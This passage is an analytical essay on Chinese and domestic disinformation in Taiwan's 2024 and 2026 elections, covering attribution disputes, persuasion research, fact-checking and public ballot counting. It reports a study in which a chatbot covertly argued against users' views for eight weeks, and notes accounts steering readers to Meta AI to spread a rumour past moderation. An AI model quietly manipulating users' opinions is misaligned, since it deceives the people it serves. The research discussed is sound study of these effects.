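The NSB does attribute its totals to China. In October 2026 it told legislators that China had spread more than 2.5 million false or disputed items about Taiwan online from January to September, up about 48 per cent from more than 1.69 million a year earlier. The bureau said the items covered subjects including energy, food security, defence and particular candidates. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports the bureau as saying that official media often created a story before "online troll armies" and public relations firms amplified it.

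Much less of the method is public. The AsiaOne article, a Reuters report, doesn't define an item, explain who has to dispute it, or give a test for Chinese origin or an error rate. We also don't know whether the bureau watched the same platforms with the same tools in both years.

The bureau's total of 2.5 million items in nine months depends on what it counts as an item. Nobody invents that many separate falsehoods, so it is presumably counting posts, comments or copies. The total comes to roughly 64,000 a week. Taiwan AI Labs collected 2.2 million comments in one week of the 2024 campaign, so if an item is one comment, the bureau's total is a small part of the traffic. One program reposting the same text could also add tens of thousands of items that nobody reads. Meta said that most of the Threads accounts Taiwan reported in November had no followers, and posts from accounts like those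 would raise the count as much as posts from popular accounts.

For the same reasons, a 48 per cent rise might reflect more propaganda, cheaper automation or better monitoring. I suspect all three played a part.

Taiwan's police have been more cautious. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that they had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November and had passed on 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects. When reporters asked whether the disinformation came from China, Kuo Shih-chieh, a deputy head of the National Police Agency, said this was hard to determine because the perpetrators used VPNs. Police have to connect a person to an offence, while an intelligence service can make a judgement about a pattern and may have secret sources. Still, the 193 suspects suggest that plenty of election disinformation is home-grown.

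The bureau can reasonably refuse to publish a full list of accounts, since operators would use it to learn which accounts had escaped detection. It could instead publish a random sample of a few hundred items, with the reason for classifying each one as Chinese, and let outside researchers check the classifications.

### "Blue Sky 1010"

The most disputed attribution of the 2026 campaign concerns an anonymous X account called "Blue Sky 1010". Early in November, private footage of uncertain authenticity began circulating with posts about a television presenter's personal life. The presenter reported the material to the police and has publicly denied the claims. The early posts did not mention DPP politicians, but as the vote approached, the account began to insinuate that several, including Shen, were involved in a sexual scandal.

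On 26 November, two days before the vote, the commentator Hsu Chin-huang saw many accounts commenting "Blue Sky" under unrelated posts to get readers to search for the rest. Shen's campaign denied the rumours the next day and said it had filed a complaint. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reports that supporters of the KMT and TPP also shared and discussed the material widely. Hsu, who says the rumours targeted him too, thinks they hurt Shen among conservative voters.

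On 3 December the head of the Criminal Investigation Bureau, Chiu Shao-chou, said police had found connections through IP addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore. He said they had also found signs of foreign data centres and VPNs, and would ask for help from abroad. Commentators in SETN's *抹黃沈伯洋「藍色天空」IP追出這3國* (2026) called the affair a Chinese operation. In SETN's *「藍色天空」查出境外IP* (2026), Shen also spoke of overseas manipulation and criticised the KMT and TPP for blocking national security bills.

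Taiwan AI Labs reached a different conclusion on 4 December, in a study with the German Institute Taipei. It found no involvement by Chinese state media and a low share of posts from abroad, and called the operation highly localised. According to SETN, 90 per cent of the posts appeared in the 72 hours before the vote. The lab also found 641 coordinated accounts that posted little but commented heavily on Facebook. Some of them urged people to ask Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, about the rumour, which is a way around moderation because the comment itself contains no allegation.

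The police evidence only weakly supports a Chinese origin, because a VPN can make a user in either Taipei or Beijing appear to be in Singapore. The lab's evidence is better, but it mainly describes how the rumour spread. A foreign operator who wanted to stay hidden would keep state media out of it and let Taiwanese users share the rumour, and might also rent accounts that looked local.

The people who wrote the first posts, those who ran the 641 accounts and the voters who passed the story on could be three unconnected groups. A malicious individual might have started the rumour, and a political operator might have noticed its potential three weeks later. No published evidence ties the rumour to the KMT's campaign or to Beijing. Investigators have also not established whether the footage is genuine or whether anyone made it with AI. When journalists asked about Chinese involvement, cabinet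 spokeswoman Li Hui-chih cited other cases of interference reported by the BBC and Reuters, according to SETN.

If the companies that rented out the servers kept records, those could settle part of this question. Without them, the answer remains unknown, though the lab's findings make a local operation somewhat more likely.

### The dispute over the label

Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwan's elections or spreading disinformation, and its media accuse its accusers of similar conduct. On 2 December the *Straits Herald* published an article about Shen, who founded Doublethink Lab, in which one Taiwanese influencer mocked him as a cognitive warfare expert who targeted ordinary Taiwanese. The article relied on supposedly leaked minutes in which Shen admitted to placing informants in LINE groups and using bots to screen messages there. It also quoted Liu Tsai-wei, a KMT councillor in Taipei,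 who had asked in March 2025 whether Shen was breaking privacy law and wanted the authorities to investigate.

The minutes came from an online forum, and the newspaper offered no proof that they were genuine. The newspaper is also not a neutral critic, since the same payer funded ads for it and for the page that attacked Shen. Liu's question about privacy still deserves an answer. Investigators complain that they cannot see into private LINE groups, but there are good reasons not to let them join under false names.

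KMT politicians have complained for years that the DPP "paints them red" by treating criticism of the government as service to Beijing. In a hostile column about Shen, the commentator Chang Ta-wei argues that Shen and the DPP label ordinary travel, trade and online exchange with the mainland "cognitive warfare", casting suspicion on Taiwanese businesspeople, mainland students and mainland spouses. The column is partisan, but the worry is reasonable, since investigators who relied on similarity of content would have to suspect many ordinary opposition voters.

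The institutions involved make the complaint more persuasive. The NSB answers to a DPP president and has not published its criteria. Doublethink Lab's founder and former chair was the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei while the group was investigating accounts that mostly criticised the DPP. When critics attacked the lab for taking money from a foundation linked to George Soros, it replied that its donors do not direct its work, that it has never spent money on any party or politician's campaign, that its board members have always been unpaid and that accountants check its finances, according to SETN. This reply addresses the funding but not the founder's tie to the DPP. Publishing the list of accounts would do more to reassure a KMT supporter.

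There are good answers to the general charge of bias, though. Some of the evidence comes from organisations with no stake in Taiwanese party politics, such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The findings also do not always suit the DPP. For example, Taiwan AI Labs called "Blue Sky 1010" a local operation when many DPP supporters wanted to blame Beijing, and in October a security expert traced pages that praised Shen to a Chinese content farm.

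Reuters and IORG, a Taipei research group, found that Chinese state media increasingly amplify Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and politicians linked to the KMT. The speech is domestic and lawful, and only the amplification is foreign. A careful investigator can report the amplification without accusing the speaker of anything, but most readers will miss that distinction when a headline about "Chinese cognitive warfare" appears beside a KMT politician's photo.

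When Doublethink Lab presented its findings on the 2024 election, its senior analyst Jerry Yu acknowledged that it is difficult to tell manipulation from real public opinion, according to Taiwan News. Austin Wang avoids some of this problem by looking for changes in behaviour. He told Chew that Chinese content farms post about subjects such as health on normal days and then "suddenly talk about Chinese narratives when needed". An investigator who documents such a switch, along with a false location or a hidden payer, can show that an account is deceptive without judging its opinions, which other people may legitimately post under their own names.

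## Whether the campaigns changed minds or votes

Tracing a fake account to an office in Hebei doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind in Taiwan. Arguments about the campaigns often confuse how much the operators post, how many views they get, what viewers come to believe, and how those viewers vote. Most published figures cover posts and views because those are the easiest to count. The NSB's count of 2.5 million items, for example, measures only output.

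### Twenty-nine views each

FactLink's total of 675 million views is the largest audience figure from the 2026 campaign. Taiwan has about 23 million residents, so the total comes to about 29 views per resident. But it includes repeat views, views from other countries, and views of the accounts' non-political videos.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. If a tenth of the views were of political videos and four-fifths of those came from Taiwan, that would be 54 million views, or a little over two per resident. If the average viewer saw ten of the clips, 5.4 million people would have seen at least one, which is less than a quarter of the population. At 15 seconds a clip, they would have watched for an average of two and a half minutes. The same 54 million views could also have come from 540,000 enthusiasts who watched a hundred clips each and probably disliked the DPP already.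 Only Meta has the data to work out the real figures.

### Verdicts on the 2024 campaigns

Five days after the 2024 presidential election, ASPI judged that the Chinese operations had probably had "a minimal impact on the integrity of the election results", and gave most of the credit to Taiwan's civil society. But it conceded that the effect was difficult to assess, and its main evidence was that Lai had won. It considered whether anti-DPP content had helped deprive the party of its legislative majority, and thought discontent over domestic policy and the cost of living was a likelier reason. ASPI's analysts knew the campaigns well and this is a sensible guess, but they had not measured anyone's opinions.

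Google had better data, though only on views and engagement. Butler reports in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* that Spamouflage, which Google calls Dragonbridge, published a great deal on YouTube and Blogger but got little engagement. Most of its content had no political message. Jao quotes Google's finding that the "Secret History" campaign had "practically no engagement from organic users", meaning real people outside the network.

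Google can see all the traffic on its own platforms, so this is strong evidence that few people watched that network there. It does not cover the clips that spread through Taiwanese Facebook groups and LINE. Some Chinese-run channels do get many views, such as the YouTube network with almost 120 million.

Doublethink Lab's analysts left open how much influence the 2024 campaigns had, according to Taiwan News. That was the most defensible position, because researchers who cannot tell which posts belong to a campaign cannot work out who saw them, and so cannot estimate the campaign's effect.

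### What TikTok users believe

Surveys come closer to measuring belief. In March 2025 Doublethink Lab asked Taiwanese people whether they agreed that the United States would not send help if China attacked. Among active TikTok users, 22.3 per cent strongly agreed, compared with 13.5 per cent of inactive users, according to Taiwan News. Eric Hsu, a researcher at the lab, said that frequent TikTok use was associated with scepticism about Taiwan's democracy and with pro-China views, whatever party people supported. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that a November 2024 survey by IORG had similar findings.

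TikTok may have caused some of the difference, but people also choose their apps. Someone who distrusts Beijing may avoid TikTok because a Chinese company owns it, so the app's audience could be more China-friendly even if its videos persuaded nobody. Comparing supporters of the same party removes only part of this problem, since two DPP voters can feel differently about China.

The lab also found that doubts about the United States had grown since its 2024 survey. Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys, so Taiwanese people may have had reasons for doubt that did not come from TikTok. A more convincing study would question the same people before and after they started using the app.

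### A newspaper experiment in 2020

The best evidence that pro-Beijing messages can change votes in Taiwan comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, tested the effect of the *China Times*, the newspaper that covered the false paternity story about Lai in 2024. The experiment took place before the January 2020 presidential election, in which Tsai faced Beijing's preferred candidate, Han Kuo-yu of the KMT.

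Kao recruited 2,077 adults and randomly assigned those who did not already follow the paper. Half got a link to a website with the paper's political news, a fifth got a link to a similar site with its entertainment news, and the rest got nothing. For two weeks, the people with links received daily reminders and could earn about five US dollars by averaging three minutes a day on the site. The political site carried 106 unaltered articles, which praised Han and were mostly negative about Tsai.

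Support for Han rose by 20.3 percentage points among people assigned to the political news, compared with 8.7 points in the entertainment group and 7.7 in the group without a website. Kao estimates the effect at 12.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.0 to 18.3. Views of China also became more favourable. Only about half the people with links opened the site, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

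The effect came from people who belonged to no party and people who already leaned towards Beijing. Voters sceptical of China did not switch to Han, and there was some evidence that the articles made them like him and China less. Many KMT sympathisers were unsure about Han, an unconventional populist, and 35 per cent of participants who had voted KMT in 2012 were still undecided a month before the vote. The newspaper probably brought some of them back to a party they would have chosen anyway.

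The study's main weakness is that more than half of the participants dropped out. The dropout rate was similar in every group, however, and a smaller effect remained when Kao assumed that the website had not changed the dropouts. The votes are self-reported, though a separate test found no sign that people were hiding their choices.

Kao also made a rough estimate of how many votes the newspaper's website had won for Han:

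- The site had 28.25 million visits a month, or about 14 million in two weeks.
- Links on social media and other websites brought in 14.48 per cent of these, which gives about 2.05 million chance readers.
- If 74.9 per cent of them voted and the paper persuaded 15.9 per cent of those, Han gained about 244,000 votes, or 1.7 points of his 38.6 per cent share.

The estimate of 1.7 points is probably too high. If the typical visitor followed four links in two weeks, the visits came from a quarter as many people, and the gain falls to about 0.4 points. The 15.9 per cent also comes from participants who averaged at least a minute a day on the site, whereas a chance reader may have opened one article. The traffic figures date from five years after the election. Even a gain of 1.7 points would not have changed the result, since Han lost by 18.5.

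The experiment shows that reading a familiar newspaper for two weeks can sway undecided Taiwanese voters. A new Threads account lacks a newspaper's reputation and does not get as much of readers' time, so fake accounts may have the most influence when an established outlet picks up their story.

### How far language models persuade

Language models are good at changing opinions when people agree to talk to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them.

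A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, further than a 200-word message from the same model. This implies a shift of about seven points from the message and about ten from the conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Chen Changxiao's group and GoLaxy both wanted to tailor messages to individuals, but personalisation added only 0.43 points on average in these experiments. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Extra training in persuasion raised a small open model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o. An operator could therefore run a persuasive model on an ordinary office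 computer.

People don't always act on a change of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and the approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A campaign could therefore lower voters' opinion of a candidate without affecting how they vote, or prompt them to act while their views stay the same. Signing an online petition also takes much less commitment than abandoning one's party in an election.

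### When persuasion has to fit into ordinary life

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment from November 2026 with 3,160 American voters. They used a chatbot platform built for the study for four weeks to get used to it, and used it for their own purposes throughout. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an unmodified assistant, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

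The eight weeks of quiet argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

The quiet assistant rarely had an opportunity to argue its position on basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 per cent of the group still did not see it mentioned.

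| Experiment | What people received | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One 200-word message | About 7 points on a 100-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation, about nine minutes on average | About 10 points on the same scale |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 21 points in support for a policy |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive assistant | 1 point in support for a policy |
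| Kao | A link to two weeks of newspaper articles | 12 points in reported votes |

The British figures measure how far people moved along a scale, and the others measure how many people changed sides, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

None of these experiments resembles reading a short post from a stranger on Threads. The researchers paid participants for their attention, while a Threads user can scroll past in a second. A chatbot can also answer each person's objections and give more evidence than a post, which has room for only one or two claims. On a real forum, other people argue back, and the platform tends to show political posts to users who already agree with them. These differences suggest that the effect of a single post is far below seven points.

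However, the experiments may understate the effect of a campaign that makes an opinion look popular, because none of them showed participants dozens of seemingly independent people agreeing with each other. Fake accounts also avoid a problem the quiet assistant had, because their operators can post about politics whenever they like. If operators build the bots that Zhou Zhongyuan and his co-authors imagined in 2023, which answer other users at length, some of those exchanges would be more like the laboratory conversations.

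### What the election results can show

The DPP won the presidency in 2024 and gained five cities and counties in 2026, but these results can't show whether the campaigns failed, because nobody knows how Taiwan would have voted without them. The DPP's island-wide share in 2026 was 6.5 points higher than in 2022, according to Sondagio. Without the campaigns it might have risen by 7.5 points, or by only 5.5 if Beijing's treatment of Puma Shen angered some people into voting for his party.

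The DPP's defeats are also weak evidence that the campaigns worked. Shen, one of the main targets, lost Taipei by eight points, but Wu points out that the DPP has not won the city since 1994. Some of the fake Threads users said they were too disappointed to vote, presumably to discourage others from voting. Turnout was about 65 per cent, and nobody knows what it would have been without these posts.

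In Yunlin, 87 voters switching from the DPP to the KMT would have reversed the 173-vote margin, which was a twentieth of a percentage point. Researchers could not detect an effect that small. An ordinary two-group experiment on a close race would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of one percentage point, and Kao's final sample was 949 people. Researchers therefore cannot rule out that a campaign decided the county, but there is no evidence that one did.

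### Distraction, division and distrust

Many people who study these campaigns think winning votes is not the main aim. Jao asks why the campaigns continue if they rarely convince anyone, and points to evidence that China wants to distract the public and change the subject. That evidence comes from research led by Gary King at Harvard on posts that the Chinese government fabricates for its own citizens. In China, censors can also remove unwelcome posts, which makes it easier to change the subject there than in Taiwan.

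Taiwanese officials and scholars talk more about division and distrust. Kuo Shih-chieh of the National Police Agency told reporters that many false posts had no direct connection to the election and were meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system. Chew reports that Chen Fang-yu, a political scientist at Soochow University, said the posts use personal attacks and provocation to deepen ordinary disagreements.

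On this view, even praise can do damage. Voters who believed the accusation that Shen had bought the online praise he received in October 2026 might have suspected his genuine supporters too. Later that month a fake film poster showed Chiang Wan-an as a gun-carrying hero eliminating three opponents. Chiang's campaign denied any involvement and went to the police. Such a poster can make both sides angrier, and its maker could be from either side, from China, or just someone making a joke.

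Distrust can also extend to true information. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on a genuine one can call it a fake and hope to be believed. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". Some of the conditions for it have appeared in Taiwan, in the uncertainty over the 2023 recording of Ko Wen-je and the film of Taipei 101. But in the best-documented Taiwanese cases, the material was false and the politicians were right to deny it.

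These explanations can account for almost any outcome, because a campaign that wins no votes can be said to have aimed at distrust instead. Distraction and distrust should count as effects only if researchers can measure them. The campaigns may also persist because staff can report activity and contractors need new orders. Chinese police, for example, told their superiors how many posts they had made.

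To test for distraction, researchers could compare what users unconnected to the campaign discuss before and after a burst of its posts. If Taiwanese users repeatedly drop a subject that is awkward for Beijing and take up the campaign's subject instead, the campaign is probably distracting them. A rise in the campaign's own posts would not be enough to show this.

Researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly to detect a rise in division or distrust. Doublethink Lab found around the 2024 election that more than half of Taiwanese had faith in their democratic system, but a single survey cannot show a decline. Even if repeated surveys showed a decline, the campaign might not have caused it, because a scandal or a recession can also reduce trust. Researchers would also need to know which participants had seen the campaign's posts, perhaps by asking volunteers to share records of their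 feeds, and then find that trust fell further among them than among similar people who had not.

The liar's dividend is the easiest to test with an experiment. Researchers could show a random half of participants a series of AI-made political clips, then ask everyone to judge a mix of genuine and fake recordings. Suppose people who had not seen the clips believed 80 per cent of the genuine recordings and 40 per cent of the fakes. If those who had seen them believed 78 and 20 per cent, they would have become better at spotting fakes. If they believed 60 and 20 per cent, they would have become more suspicious of genuine recordings as well as fakes, as the theory predicts.

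*Foreign influencer operations* (2026) offers a model for making such an experiment realistic. The study showed Americans pro-China influencer videos in a format that copied TikTok, then asked about their views of China and invited them to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings of 1989. A Taiwanese version could use clips from the "noxparable" accounts and measure behaviour, such as whether people share a genuine news report. It should also question participants again after a month, because more than half of the effect in the British experiment had disappeared by then.

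## Fact-checking, advance warnings and open vote counting

Taiwan's fact-checkers try to answer a rumour within a day or so, often before anyone knows who started it, whereas researchers may need months to find out whether a campaign has made people more distrustful. The fact-checkers depend on the public to send them suspicious messages, and on broadcasters and ministries to spread the answers. They faced their hardest test just after the presidential election of 13 January 2024, when videos that seemed to show poll workers cheating drew millions of viewers.

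### The path of one rumour

In February 2026 a rumour spread that half the rats in Taipei's Da'an district carried hantavirus, which people catch mainly by breathing in particles from rodent droppings. The rumour cited Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, so it sounded official.

Anyone who received such a message on LINE could forward it to an account the company has run for this purpose since July 2019. *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* (Chen, 2026) describes how the account works. LINE's software looks for an existing fact-check that matches the message and shows the user the result. If it finds none, the user can send the message to one of LINE's partners, chiefly MyGoPen, Cofacts and the Taiwan FactCheck Center.

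The three groups work differently. MyGoPen, whose name comes from the Taiwanese for "don't fool me again", started in 2015 as a blog to help the founder's mother-in-law recognise scams, and is now a company with paid staff. Programmers from g0v, a Taiwanese civic technology community, built Cofacts, where anyone can register and write replies, and other users vote on them. Professional journalists have run the non-profit Taiwan FactCheck Center since 2018.

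Su and Li (2023), in *Three Musketeers against Mis/disinformation*, and the groups themselves have published some figures on their work, though from different years.

| Group | Who checks | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| MyGoPen | Company staff | About 2,000 enquiries a day in 2020, and more than 500,000 LINE users by 2026 |
| Cofacts | Volunteers | About 250 new messages a week in 2025 |
| Taiwan FactCheck Center | Journalists | More than 540 fact-checks in 2025 |

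The center's staff checked the rumour that half the rats in the district had tested positive. They found that it distorted a disease agency report on four rats caught near one confirmed case, two of which had tested positive.

The center was taking part in a drill with MyGoPen and Cofacts, its partners in an alliance formed in October 2024. Ho and Chen report in *When Rumors Spread Before the Holidays* that the members tracked nearly 20 hantavirus rumours from 10 to 13 February and published seven fact-checks, dividing the work to avoid duplication. One rumour, which spread nine months before the local elections, blamed the outbreak on Taipei's mayor, Chiang Wan-an, and his predecessor, Ko Wen-je, for cutting the rat-control budget, though both had increased it.

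Seven organisations have agreed to pass on the alliance's findings. They include two public television channels, the Central News Agency and a national association of community universities. Ministries also issue their own denials. In 2025, for example, the environment ministry rebutted claims that storm-damaged solar panels were leaking poison. According to Chen and Ho's *2025 in Review*, one of the most popular clips, which showed a bird dying after drinking near the panels, was AI-generated.

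In *AI and Disinformation in Taiwan's 2024 Election*, Hung concludes from interviews with five news organisations that the public and government-subsidised ones were more committed to verification than the two commercial broadcasters. The commercial broadcasters also tried to check claims, but political bias and the need for profit made this harder, especially online.

### Seventeen minutes, or half a day

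The best data on speed come from *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023), which compared Cofacts with the two professional groups up to 2021. When a professional fact-check already existed, Cofacts volunteers had a median response time of 17 minutes. When the professionals never covered the subject, the median was about 12 hours longer. Volunteers can answer old rumours quickly because someone has already done the research.

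Of the 879 new rumours that both Cofacts volunteers and professional fact-checkers eventually checked, Cofacts was first in 754. This exaggerates the volunteers' lead, because the researchers measured response times from when somebody asked Cofacts about a rumour, and the professionals may not have heard of it by then. The volunteers were also accurate, agreeing with the professional verdict in 317 of 321 comparable cases. Some of the four disagreements were about labels more than facts.

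But a few accounts had written most of the replies on Cofacts. One had written about 48 per cent of them, and eight others another 33 per cent. Chen reports that about 12 volunteers were answering messages each week in 2025, with roughly 21 new messages for each of them. The site has no formal vetting, so a few dishonest contributors could do real harm, although anyone can see and dispute their replies.

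Forged audio takes longer than text, as the nine-day wait for a verdict on the 2023 recording of Ko Wen-je showed.

None of these figures measures whether people believed the answers. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a review of 30 studies in which fact-checks moved political beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. On a 100-point belief scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a shift of about seven points. This is a useful effect, but most people who believed a rumour strongly would still believe it to some degree.

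In an experiment in Taiwan, reported in *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, Bauer and Wilson showed participants a real rumour and its rebuttal. They found at best mixed evidence that this polarised people, but consistent evidence of a backlash against China, even though neither text mentioned China. A rebuttal may therefore have political effects beyond correcting the facts, which is one reason KMT supporters might be suspicious of fact-checkers.

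### The vote-fraud rumours of January 2024

Rumours of a rigged election started weeks before the vote. Li found in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* that nearly half of the rumours the Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked in this period matched or resembled those from earlier elections. These recycled rumours included stories about special ink and ballot boxes with secret openings. Other rumours claimed that the United States would send teams with "advanced technology" to alter the election commission's data.

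One recycled video was genuine footage from December 2018, in which the legislator Lin Shu-fen questioned an election official about the removal of a rule that made poll workers announce how many ballots they had received before counting. The rule was back in force by the 2020 elections, but in 2024 people shared the clip as though the problem still existed.

Both losing candidates conceded on election night, but a much larger wave of rumours followed. YouTube and TikTok users posted what looked like eyewitness evidence, and others forwarded it to LINE and Facebook. In one video, a poll worker took a stack of ballots out of a large black bag. Other users posted photographs of tally sheets as proof of manipulation, or pointed to odd numbers in live television coverage. A video described by the Taipei Times showed a woman recording a vote in the wrong candidate's column.

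The woman had made a real mistake. According to MyGoPen, voters at the polling station noticed it and workers quickly corrected the count, but whoever edited the video cut that part. Most of the other clips also misrepresented normal procedures or showed an error without its correction. The center found one TikTok video in which someone had spliced together scenes from different moments to make poll workers seem to add votes illegally.

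None of the techniques Li lists requires AI, and nobody has traced the rumours to China. Many of the clips seem to have been filmed inside polling stations, and the captions were in colloquial Taiwanese style. Supporters of Ko Wen-je, many of them young, shared the videos widely. His popularity online had led many people to think he might win, but he came third. Eve Chiu, who heads the center, thought some people "genuinely believed" the videos. The episode is therefore good evidence of how Taiwan deals with a sudden wave of false claims, but weaker evidence of how it would deal with a foreign campaign built on synthetic video.

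### How Taiwan counts its ballots

Taiwan has no postal voting, and workers count the paper ballots at the polling station where people cast them. The main steps are simple:

1. After voting ends, workers open the boxes in front of anyone who wants to watch, including supervisors from the political parties.
2. A worker holds up each ballot and announces the choice on it.
3. Another worker records the vote on a tally sheet that the observers can see.
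4. The station reports its result, and the election commission adds up the totals.

This openness supplied the material for the rumours, because people can film thousands of tired workers, some of whom will make mistakes. It also made the rumours easy to check. The center's staff identified the polling stations in the videos, then interviewed workers and party supervisors who had been there. They compared the station workers' written results with those held by television stations and the election commission. To change a result without leaving a discrepancy, a forger would have had to alter all of these records and persuade the observers to keep quiet.

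Lai's 13.6-point lead over Ko also made hidden fraud implausible. Moving one vote from Ko to Lai changes the gap by two votes, so poll workers would have had to misrecord about 6.8 per cent of all ballots, or one in 15, to turn a Ko victory into the announced result. Observers who caught a single misplaced vote would almost certainly have noticed fraud on that scale.

### Why the rumours faded

Fact-checkers published their findings within days, and the Central Election Commission held a news conference to answer the claims. Popular YouTubers also explained the count, including Froggy Chiu, who has more than 600,000 subscribers. Their explanations mattered because the rumours had spread mainly among young people on YouTube and TikTok, who might never have seen a commission news conference. Most mainstream media that reported the allegations also reported the evidence against them.

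Li says the rumours and anger died down within a few days. PBS's *How Taiwan preserved election integrity by fighting back against disinformation* compared the danger with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and noted that Taiwan avoided anything similar.

Li credits the transparent count, the fact-checkers, the influencers and the media. This is convincing, since the checkers could not have disproved the videos so quickly without the public records. But there are other possible explanations. The margin was wide, and Hou and Ko had already conceded, so no losing candidate was telling supporters to keep fighting, as Donald Trump did in 2020. Most online rumours also fade within days, whether or not anyone answers them. One election is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed, and people may have kept believing the claims even as the posts declined.

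The rumours also keep coming back. During the 2025 vote on recalling KMT legislators, most of the false claims the center saw were about voting procedures, though many seemed to come from public unease with an unfamiliar process rather than malice. In November 2026, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau again listed election-fraud rumours among the common types of election disinformation, according to Chew.

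The close races of 2026 are a harder test. In a race as close as Yunlin's, the margin is too small to justify dismissing a video of a few miscounted votes. But the court that ordered the recount can have the paper ballots examined again. An electronic system without a paper record would leave the losing side with much less to check.

### Warning people before they meet the lie

Advance warning, or prebunking, means telling people about a likely falsehood or trick before they meet it. The idea comes from vaccination. Seeing a weakened version of a lie, with the reasons it is wrong, should make people more resistant to the real thing. A warning can cover one expected rumour, such as secret openings in ballot boxes, or a general technique, such as presenting two extremes as the only choices.

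Fact-checkers in Taiwan can predict many election rumours because they have circulated before. When the center debunked the stories about ink and ballot boxes before the 2024 vote, it also warned people who had not yet heard them. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* reports that media and civil society groups had been issuing warnings for weeks and months. Chen-Ling Hung of National Taiwan University said the warnings had gradually made people more vigilant. This is plausible, but it is not based on a comparison of people who received the warnings with people who did not.

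Experiments in other countries provide better evidence that warnings can work. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) describes a trial with 4,293 American voters, each of whom read an article promoting a false election rumour, such as the claim that voter fraud had changed the results. Beforehand, some read a warning about that rumour and the others read an article about remote work, both written by a language model. Those who had read a warning believed the rumour less, and the effect lasted for at least a week. Their confidence in national elections also rose, but only in the short term. Language models can evidently write useful warnings cheaply, as well as reword propaganda.

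Researchers ran similar experiments around the 2022 elections in the United States and Brazil. Some participants read how officials keep elections secure, and others read that allies of the losing president had accepted the result. Both approaches raised confidence and reduced belief in fraud, but the explanation of election security had a stronger effect over time. In a follow-up experiment in the United States, that explanation worked only when the researchers left out the warning that readers would meet false claims. The benefit probably came mostly from the new facts, and telling people to expect lies may have made them more suspicious of everything.

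This finding suits Taiwan, which has concrete facts to offer. A short film could show a poll worker recording a vote in the wrong column, an observer objecting, and the worker correcting the sheet. Viewers would then understand what was happening if someone posted only the mistake.

A warning can also make people doubt genuine information. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment on this problem, designed for 750 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, four of which received some form of briefing, and asked them to rate true and false claims. Teaching people the common strategies of misinformation improved their judgement without making them more cynical. About 15 per cent of those assigned to the strategy briefings dropped out, compared with 8 per cent in the other groups, but the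 main results pointed in the same direction when the researchers allowed for this. The experiment took only two days, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

The effects are smaller in ordinary use. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) discusses a large field experiment in which researchers showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques. The most effective video, on false choices, had an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.13. If half the viewers would otherwise have answered correctly, that would raise the share to about 56 or 57 per cent. To estimate the effect on Twitter, the paper has to assume that it lasts a month and that people who recognise manipulation also share less of it, but neither assumption is safe.

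### Grading the defences

The table grades each measure by the strongest evidence for it.

| Measure | Grade | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false claim | Tested in experiments, including one in Taiwan | Whether corrections reach the people who believed the claim |
| Warning about a specific election rumour | Tested in experiments in the United States and Brazil | Whether Taiwan's own warnings worked |
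| Teaching people to recognise manipulation | Tested in experiments | Whether it lasts, and whether it reduces sharing |
| Counting ballots in public | Supported by a close case study (2024) | How much it mattered compared with the concessions and the wide margin |
| Reporting messages through LINE | Supported by close study of its speed and accuracy | Whether users believe the replies |
| Having media and ministries repeat findings | Supported by a close case study (2024) | What any one partner adds |
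| Media literacy classes | Only asserted | Almost everything |

A measure with a lower grade may be just as useful. Public counting, for example, may never be tested in an experiment, because nobody can randomly assign polling stations to count in secret. It also has benefits unrelated to propaganda, such as catching honest mistakes.

### Messages that nobody reports

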